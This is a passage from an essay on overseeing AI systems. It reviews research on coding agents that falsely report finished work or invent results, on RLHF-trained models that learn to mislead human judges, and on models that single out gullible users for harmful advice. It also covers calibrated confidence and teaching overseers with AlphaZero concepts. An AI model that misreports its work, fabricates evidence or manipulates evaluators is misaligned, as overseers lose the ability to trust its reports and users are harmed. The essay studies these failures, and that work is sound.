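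Many of the false reports described real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place and the user's request was unfinished. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" but left out that the health check had passed on the previous version. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' failure reports, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misdescribing its own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating.

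Scientific work has similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of inspected cases. It also cites two case studies where the problem was selective reporting rather than fabrication. Selective reports are harder to catch by reading, because each number in them can be genuine.

A small change to the prompt can stop agents from hiding some failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools, such as a database lookup, had failed to return a value. The agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a standard failure state for the agents to report cut this rate about tenfold. This suggests that agents report more failures when the report has a place for them. This fix works less well when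 training has taught an agent to look successful.

### When a clear explanation ends the inquiry

Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that a clear explanation can stop readers from looking for what it leaves out. People can't investigate every question fully, so they need a rough way of deciding when they have thought enough. In his account, they treat confusion as a reason to continue and a feeling of clarity as a reason to stop. That feeling usually comes with understanding, but it can also come without it, so someone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop before they find the flaws in an explanation.

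According to Nguyen, a manipulator can make an explanation as neat as they like because it doesn't have to be true, and it has to hold up only until the reader stops examining it. A simple explanation can also stop people from looking further, even if no one intends it to. In his example, universities reduce teaching quality to scores, and administrators find the scores so easy to combine and compare that they stop asking whether the scores measure good teaching.

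Nguyen's evidence comes mainly from research on how easily people process information. People are more likely to accept a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible typeface. Those studies concern whether people believe a claim, which is a related but different question from when they stop checking an argument. He calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

If he is right, an overseer is less likely to open the full text when the summary feels clear. Suppose readers who miss the error in the 6-step summary go on to read all 30 steps half the time when the summary leaves them uneasy, but only 10% of the time when it feels clear. With the same 40% chance of catching the error in the full text, readers catch it in about 31% of cases overall if the summary left them uneasy and about 17% if it felt clear. These figures are invented too, but they show that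 readers can catch fewer errors with a smoother summary even if it contains the same steps.

Nguyen recommends that people learn to be suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept. That is good advice about conspiracy theories, but it is harder to apply to an AI system that is usually right. The tally of 100,000 people is clear because it is a good explanation, and an overseer who distrusted it for being clear would waste her time. People also benefit from some signal for when to stop inquiring, as the philosopher Alexis Elder (2026) points out in slides about how people cope with too much information, which respond to Nguyen. Research that Nguyen cites found that ease of understanding is a better guide to truth when true statements outnumber false ones. An overseer of a system that is right 95% of the time can therefore do well by trusting clear answers, but this won't protect her from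 the 5% that are wrong if they are equally clear.

### Readers who cannot follow the full version

The tired reader who caught 40% of errors understood the subject, but the administrator would catch none of the errors in 30 steps of pharmacology. For her, a summary that gives a 14% chance of catching an error is an improvement. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) also found that readers understood expert texts significantly better after a model had simplified them with as little loss of information as possible, though it notes that simplification does not solve every problem.

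This is a good argument against simply handing her the full text, but it has two limits. First, comprehension tests measure whether readers understand what the text says, and someone can fully understand the claim that 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 are prime without learning that the general claim is false. Second, the 14% depends on how the system chooses the six steps. If it deliberately leaves out the faulty one, the administrator won't catch the error in either version, and the summary may be worse for her because she would probably ask a pharmacist about 30 steps she can't read but may sign after reading six that she can.

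### What an overseer's version must keep

A simplified explanation for a student can leave out a lot, because she can hear the bath explanation now and learn about gentamicin next week, and no patient's treatment depends on what she believes in the meantime. The overseer's decision takes effect when she signs, so her explanation has to include any detail that could change that decision.

The first of these is the assumptions. For the screening letter, that means writing "about 2 in 100, if 1 in 1,000 of the people receiving this letter has the disease", because the lawyer knows who is on the mailing list and can check the condition. For phenytoin, it means stating the assumption that the level rises in proportion to the dose. The administrator can't judge that herself, but she can read the sentence to a pharmacist over the phone.

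Her version should also show the step the system is least sure of, including anything it tried and failed to do. Suppose the 6-step summary always includes the step the system considers weakest, and that this step is the faulty one half the time. If the other five steps are chosen at random, the summary contains the error about 59% of the time. A reader who catches it at the same 70% rate then finds it in 41% of cases, the same as the tired reader of the full argument, but reads only a fifth as much.

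A system that is hiding the error will name some other step as the weakest. The overseer therefore needs access to the full argument, with its steps numbered and each sentence of the summary citing the steps it covers, and she should pick the other five steps herself, at random. The system has to commit to the full text before she picks, or it could rewrite a step after she asks to see it. Even if the system always points her to a sound step, her own choices include the faulty one 17% of the time, and she catches the error in 12% of all cases. Over 20 such arguments, she has about a 92% chance of catching at least one error.

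These figures hold only if she can judge a step once she sees it. For a letter about screening she often can, since most of the steps are arithmetic. For antibiotics, she would have to send her five steps to the pharmacist, who could check them much faster than all 30.

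## How explanations persuade readers who cannot check them

A summary can mislead an overseer by leaving out the faulty step, and an explanation can mislead her by making a wrong answer seem right. Training can make a model's arguments more convincing without improving its answers, and readers who can't check those arguments have little protection against this.

### Training on approval

When developers reward a model for human approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it can earn more reward by giving better answers or by making bad answers look better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which happens.

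They chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a small model received two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, another small model had to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests.

The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards. One came from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. In a pilot study for programming, they found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

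The researchers then had people judge answers written before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without telling them which model had written each answer. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had 3 minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Reading the whole passage would have taken about 16 minutes, so they had to rely partly on the answer's argument. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

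| | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by only 1.8 points in the experiment where approval rose by 9.4. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

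The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments consistently supported one answer, while the original model's sometimes switched sides halfway through. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on testing instead, and its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout made the error easy to find.

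Wen and colleagues also trained control models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it did under the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the persuasion, rather than reinforcement learning alone. In the reading task, the control model's arguments were often unconvincing and many judges said they were unsure, which fits OpenAI's legibility results.

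### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious flaw in the reading experiment's code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. Using GPT-4o's judgement, they estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer had enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the story at all. So the trained model usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward could depend only on how plausible the argument sounded. In their rerun, the model learned to pick the same letter almost every time.

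They then gave both models the full stories, switching to a newer model that could fit them in its input and letting it reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, and the original result depends on details of the setup.

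Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also can't read everything. But the 2024 paper does not mention this and presents the setup as standard.

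The 24-point rise in accepted wrong answers is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary training. It is better evidence about the narrower case in which the model can't work out the answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Competent developers would avoid that case when training a model to answer questions about a story, but it is harder to avoid when a system recommends an antibiotic and the raters know as little pharmacology as the hospital administrator.

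### Rewarding belief

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies the same incentive in isolation, rewarding two small models only for how far they shifted a simulated listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. Fabrication also rose. After 100 steps of training, 73% of attempts to persuade a neutral listener contained at least one false claim, as did nearly all attempts to persuade a stubborn one. The larger model's count of fabricated claims more than doubled, and the fabrication carried over to subjects outside its training.

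The simulated listeners couldn't look anything up, so the models faced no penalty for fabricating. The administrator reading 30 steps of pharmacology is in the same position as those listeners. When a listener resisted, the model invented more. An overseer who demands more convincing arguments but can't check them may create the same pressure to fabricate if her reactions are used in training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a similar case in a public product. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this incredibly powerful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when people's preferences push a model towards such agreement. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems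 have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users. Such training differs from training on paid raters' judgements because the model may know something about the user.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model does with that knowledge. They trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but a minority rated encouragement highly. Each conversation began with background on the user, which suggested that those in the minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

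When gullible users were only 2% of all users, the model still learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't say that they were gullible. This is a rational way to earn the reward, since each group gives high ratings to a different kind of answer.

An auditor who looks at average behaviour would probably miss this. If 2% of conversations involve susceptible users, an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with 2% susceptible users also scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice. In another setting, an assistant learned to claim that a failed flight booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful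 conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

All of the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice, so the study can't show how many real people would do so. It does show that very little such feedback is needed if the model can recognise who gives it.

A system that adapts its explanations to the reader has to estimate what the reader knows. When it explains the drip to the administrator, that estimate also shows which errors she can't catch. Suppose a hospital trains its system on staff approvals, and pharmacists reject recommendations with weak reasons while administrators reject ones that sound uncertain. The system could then learn to write careful arguments for the pharmacists and confident ones for the administrators. A pharmacist who checked only the explanations written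 for pharmacists would find nothing wrong, so she also needs to check the ones written for administrators.

### Explanations and confidence

Even a model with no training in persuasion can make readers more confident than they should be. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with visual puzzles in which people choose the panel that completes a pattern. In their first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the answer. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation raised confidence slightly, to 3.81, but did not improve accuracy,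 which was 48.8%.

In the second study, 100 students each attempted 10 puzzles, either alone or with one of four kinds of help, with 20 students in each group. The AI system was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. When it was wrong, students who saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time (13 of 80 attempts), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for students who saw the probability the system gave to each option.

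The difference across the four kinds of help was not statistically significant (p = .055), though it looks dramatic. If the kind of help made no difference, chance would produce a spread at least this large about 5.5% of the time. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called *The Persuasion Paradox* and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. Cohen and colleagues revised it in August 2026, dropped that title and now conclude that the best kind of help depends on the task.

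There are other reasons not to rely on the two percentages. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised image model, and the researchers chose the puzzles for each group separately to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Claude's mistakes may have been easier to believe. The probabilities were the image model's raw scores, not adjusted to match how often it was right. The students' overall accuracy also hardly differed, at 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, because students with explanations accepted more of the right answers.

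### Whether the reader can check what it says

Cohen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Again, 20 students in each group answered 10 questions, with a system that was right on six.

| Help in addition to the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
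| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group that saw the model's explanations did better than the system's own 60%. It scored 24 points higher than the group that saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from rejecting more wrong ones.

The evidence for the second part is weaker than it looks because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy (H = 22.30), and one of them is probably a copying error. In the puzzle study, groups of the same size with a similar spread in recovery produced a statistic of 7.59, so the error is most likely in the recovery figure. The gain in overall accuracy is large and the reported averages are consistent with it, but the paper doesn't establish whether the explanations significantly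 improved how well people caught mistakes. Even with explanations, the students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. If the model claims that an argument confuses a cause with a coincidence, the student can reread the argument and see. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes and positions, which is tedious. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every LSAT answer choice, which gives the reader something to compare, while for the puzzles they asked Claude to defend the answer it thought best. Because the two studies also used different models, we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the contrast.

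SmarterArticles describes five experiments from 2023 in which Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance on the AI when they make checking easier. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which reviews work on how people judge their own understanding, reports that longer explanations raised confidence in AI answers without helping people tell right ones from wrong ones. It also cites a study in which explanations helped when they showed how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own.

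People who already know the subject can check an answer against their own knowledge. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. But when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. The features of an explanation that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer. An administrator probably won't do as well as these teams, because she seldom starts with an answer of her own.

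True claims have some advantage even when readers get no feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant arguing with people in conversation persuaded them 81% of the time when it defended a true answer and 48% when it defended a false one. False arguments that succeed about half the time are still dangerous if readers can't tell them from true ones. Telling people the right answer after each question helped a lot when the assistant gave only short hints, reducing reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4% while reliance on helpful ones stayed roughly the same. In full conversations, false arguments also seemed to persuade people less often, falling from 61% to 42%, but this change was not statistically significant. Outcome feedback is probably the most direct remedy for over-reliance where outcomes arrive quickly, but a patient's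 reaction to the wrong antibiotic, for example, may take days to appear and may have several possible causes.

### Polish as a lost signal

Readers who can't follow an argument often judge it by how well it is written. This used to be a reasonable shortcut in mathematics, because people who didn't understand a subject could rarely write like those who did. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". A language model trained on a vast amount of mathematical text can write like a good mathematician whether or not its proof works.

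A hypothetical example shows how much a reader loses when good writing no longer indicates sound reasoning. Suppose half of the proofs submitted to a journal are sound, and 90% of the sound ones are well written but only 20% of the flawed ones are. An editor who can't follow a well-written proof can still infer that it has an 82% chance of being sound. If AI systems write the proofs and 95% of both kinds are well written, that chance falls back to 50%. If the systems improve until 90% of their proofs are sound, the editor can be 90% confident in a well-written one, but only because of the systems' record, since the quality of the writing still doesn't distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones.

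Specialists are less affected because they have other signals to judge by. In the University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, mathematicians who used AI tools on a paper describe a 25% error rate as low enough to be extremely useful to experts, but high enough to produce polished work that turns out to be flawed or uninteresting. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* refuses to trust any language model's proof that she can't verify herself. Tao suggests requiring proofs that a proof assistant can check, so that the check doesn't depend on the reader's impression.

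Skilled persuasion has also become much easier to obtain outside mathematics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some of whom had researched their topics in advance and could win £1,000. The systems' advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match a system restricted to human speed and message length. The conversations aimed to change people's opinions, so they don't measure how often an overseer would accept a wrong recommendation. But a long technical explanation also supplies more claims than a person can check in the time available.

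### Replacing the explanation

The administrator should get an explanation when she can test it against something in front of her. She can check the tally of 100,000 people with a calculator, so an explanation that shows the tally is worth reading even if training has made the system persuasive. When a recommendation rests on pharmacology, a pointer to evidence would often help her more. Suppose the system recommends a steady drip of gentamicin and has to cite the line in the hospital's guideline that covers it. The line specifies one large daily dose. She can see the conflict without knowing the pharmacology.

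The model in Wen and colleagues' reading task invented supporting evidence, so a program should confirm that any quoted sentence appears in the source before the reader sees it. The same model also quoted genuine sentences out of context, which the program won't catch, so the reader should open the source at the cited line and read the surrounding paragraph.

If the administrator cannot check anything in an argument, a *calibrated* probability is more useful to her. A system is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, rating 80 of them at 95% and 20 at 60%. If those ratings are calibrated, about 4 of the first group and 8 of the second are wrong. The administrator can send the 20 doubtful ones to a pharmacist, who could then catch 8 of the 12 errors. If she picked 20 at random, he would see only two or three errors. If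 each recommendation came with an equally fluent paragraph instead of a rating, she would have no reason to send one rather than another.

Cohen and colleagues tried a similar rule on their puzzle data. The rule accepted the system's answer when the probabilities of its top two options were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs testing on new people.

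A system's stated probability is useful only if somebody has checked it against outcomes. In the LSAT study, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw them did no better than students who saw only the answer. Unchecked probabilities can also persuade people. In the puzzle study, students who saw probabilities rated their trust in the system at 4.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for those who read explanations, although this difference was not significant. A system that has learned to seek approval has the same incentive to exaggerate its confidence as its arguments, so where possible the hospital should calculate the probability from its own records of similar cases.

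For a drug the hospital has never used, there may be no record to calculate one from. If the guideline doesn't cover the drug either, the administrator has no evidence she can check, and a longer explanation would mostly make her more comfortable about signing. She should pass the decision to the pharmacist.

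## Teaching the overseer what the system knows

Passing the gentamicin decision to the pharmacist settles that decision but leaves the administrator no better prepared for the next recommendation. The system could instead teach her enough to judge the next one herself, which would narrow the expertise gap. Teaching is hardest when the system has knowledge that no person has, because then no pharmacist can teach it either. The most careful attempt so far was in chess, where world-class players improved after studying a program that plays far better than they do, though it is hard to say how much of the program's reasoning they understood.

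### Finding a concept inside a chess program

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from the network's internal values. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network of grandmaster strength. It found that human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. A network may therefore start from ideas that people share and depart from them as it chooses a move.

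In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows possible moves and replies many steps ahead. For a given position, the researchers took the sequence of moves that the search preferred and one that it rejected. The network represents the board at each step as a long list of numbers. They looked for a set of weights for these numbers that gives a higher weighted total at every step of the preferred sequence than at the matching step of the rejected one.

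Suppose the list had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred sequence and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. Putting all the weight on the second number works because the preferred sequence then gets the higher total, 5 against 3. Adding weight to the first number would also work, but it contributes nothing because that number is 2 in both sequences. The researchers therefore asked for the smallest total weight that satisfied the comparisons, which tends to set most weights to zero. They call the remaining weights a concept. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they looked for weights that gave the preferred sequence a lower total.

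They concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's own games seemed richer than human ones. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. They also chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so the disagreements probably involve fairly advanced ideas.

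### Two filters

This procedure produces many candidate concepts, and some describe only a single position. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. Brief training on a good concept brought the earlier version to a level that had originally taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

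The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in grandmasters' games and, separately, from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so of 1,000 candidates, 24 would have passed the first filter and 17 or 18 would have passed both.

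Neither filter involved a person. The pupil had the same design as its teacher and had already had part of the same training, so a concept it learned easily could still be too hard for people. The only way to find out whether people could learn the concepts was to try them on very good players.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers recruited four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. For each concept, the players first solved four puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, and finally tried new puzzles that used the concept. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

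| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%, improving on 8 of the 13 concepts, staying level on 3 and getting worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be luck. But since each change is a whole number of puzzles, that mix of results means the standard error across the 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

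The cause of the gain is less clear. The puzzles may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. That is reasonable, but they could have tested it by having some grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions, as they did with the pupil network. After training on a single concept, the pupil also improved on random positions, which is some reason to doubt that the players' gain came from learning particular concepts.

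One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn that would otherwise shelter the black king, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference is that the black pawn is now one square further up. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on its original square.

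A player could copy the detour without knowing when one pawn move is worth a queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, which could mean either that he understood it fully but some puzzles were hard, or that he understood it only partly. After seeing AlphaZero's solution to another puzzle, a player still called the idea "hard to spot". The researchers warn that their descriptions may not capture the concepts. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports the magazine's similar conclusion that the players' comments showed some explicit understanding, but that it is difficult to tell how complete it was.

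The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show whether the players became better overseers. Players who learn to predict the program's moves will also predict its bad ones, and may approve them. This hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero is rarely wrong by human standards and other engines can check it. But the administrator needs to know when the system's recommendation is a mistake. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes the same gap between performance and understanding in ordinary chess, where grandmasters who study engines are stronger than any earlier generation but often can't fully understand the engines' play.

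Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. It covers four of the world's best players of a game with fixed rules and clear answers. The researchers expect that less skilled players would need a different kind of teaching than bare examples.

### Testing people after the explanation has gone

The grandmasters worked on the final puzzles without help from AlphaZero. This matters because someone with a good explanation in front of her may only be following instructions. The idea goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 distinguished weak machine learners, which get better at predicting from data, from *ultra-strong* ones, which can also teach people to use what they have learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies Michie's distinctions to systems that do research. On this view, the strongest test of an AI scientist is whether people it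 has taught can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measures how well a machine's explanation teaches people. One group studies some examples and a comparable group studies the machine's explanation of them. Both then tackle new cases from memory. If the first group gets 55% right and the second 65%, the explanation's effect is 10 points. An effect of zero or less means the explanation didn't help, however good it looked. Researchers had already taught people successfully with explanations built from templates, but experts had to write new templates for every subject. Language models could remove that work, but according to the paper's subtitle, their explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing which example to examine next.

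Even in an easier case, the gains can be small. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which non-experts learned about blood alcohol from the predictions of the Widmark equation, a standard formula for estimating it. On new cases without explanations, people who had earlier been shown what would have had to be different for the result to change scored 63.6%, those who had been shown its causes scored 61.4%, and a control group that had seen no explanations scored 59.0%. The best explanations therefore produced about one extra correct answer in every 22, even though the formula fits on one line. Pharmacology is much harder, although the administrator could also spend more time on it than a volunteer in an experiment.

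If one pharmacist learned something from the system and could teach it to others, the hospital would keep that knowledge after replacing the system, and the system wouldn't need to teach everybody. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) studies this with chains of people, some of which begin with a machine. Each generation chooses someone from the previous one to learn from, and the researchers predicted that the last generation in the machine-started chains would still do better than the last generation in the all-human chains. They also had participants write down their strategies, to see whether people could state the machine's counterintuitive method as well as copy it. An overseer who can state the method can check the system's next recommendation against it.

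### What she can learn next

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a *zone of proximal development*, the range between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help from someone more capable. Teaching works best within this zone. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because AlphaZero's concepts might be within the zone for them, but would almost certainly be outside it for a casual player. The administrator can already multiply, so a lesson on multiplication would waste her time, and she couldn't follow a statistical model of drug levels in intensive-care patients even with help. But she could probably learn in one sitting why some antibiotics need to stay at a steady level in the blood.

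The system has to find this range before it can use it. Li and colleagues found that language models can be poor judges of what students find hard, so asking a question would be more reliable than guessing. For example, the system could ask the administrator whether doubling a dose keeps the drug above the necessary level for twice as long. Suppose the drug's level halves every hour and a normal dose starts it at eight times the necessary level. The drug then stays above the necessary level for three hours. A double dose starts it at sixteen times the necessary level and lasts four hours, so doubling the dose adds only one hour. If she answers "twice as long", she needs to learn about half-life, and the system can use the same arithmetic to explain why a steady drip is more efficient than larger doses. If she gets it right, the system can move on.

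The best amount of guidance changes as the overseer learns. Educational psychologists have found that detailed help that benefits novices can hinder people who already know the subject, a pattern they call the *expertise reversal effect*. The usual explanation is that experts must attend to material they don't need and reconcile it with what they already know. A pharmacist who has to read about baths and taps before the dose will probably read the dose less carefully. In Schut and colleagues' study, the grandmaster who solved the most puzzles at the start improved the least, but the study used so few puzzles that this could easily be chance.

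A single explanation will therefore suit either the administrator or the pharmacist badly. An expert's version can be shorter, but it should leave out definitions and analogies and keep every number and assumption that bears on this patient. The pharmacist doesn't need to be taught what half-life is, but he does need to see which half-life the system assumed, because the patient's kidneys may be failing. If the system leaves out whatever he could fill in himself, he may fill in the usual value and never learn that the system used a different one.

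### Teaching through conversation

Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and colleagues propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model does this fitting as it goes along. The model keeps track of what the user understands and, without being asked, offers clarifications or suggests what to look at next. The user in turn learns about the model, including where it tends to go wrong. In their example, a conversational version of AlphaZero finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It then designs puzzles for one new concept, lets the player ask questions and moves on in small steps. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount of time and no way to ask why the program had rejected their moves, and they suggest that such an exchange would have helped.

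Kim and colleagues propose testing the user's understanding by having her predict the model's behavior. If it has tried to teach her what it counts as a good answer, she should be able to say how it will rate answers she hasn't seen. For concepts that nobody can look up in the model, they suggest measuring results, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. They also want the model to write a report after each conversation so that others can check what it taught. A hospital would need these reports, because without them the pharmacist couldn't know what the administrator now believes about antibiotics.

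Such tests are expensive, and Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners while developing the method. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* gives some support for this. It had 14 models stand in for the participants in the blood-alcohol experiment, and 8 of them ranked the three kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. Guessing would have produced about two matches, so the agreement was clearly not just chance. But three items can be ranked in only six ways, which makes this a coarse test, and a model that agrees with people about which explanation works best on average may not get stuck where the administrator does.

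The method also depends on the model being able to explain what it knows, and Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't explain why they do well or badly. Schut and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching with chess puzzles. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their peers. The physicist Mario Krenn, quoted in the same article, thinks AI tools might instead break a solution into pieces small enough for people to understand.

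### Training for clearer writing

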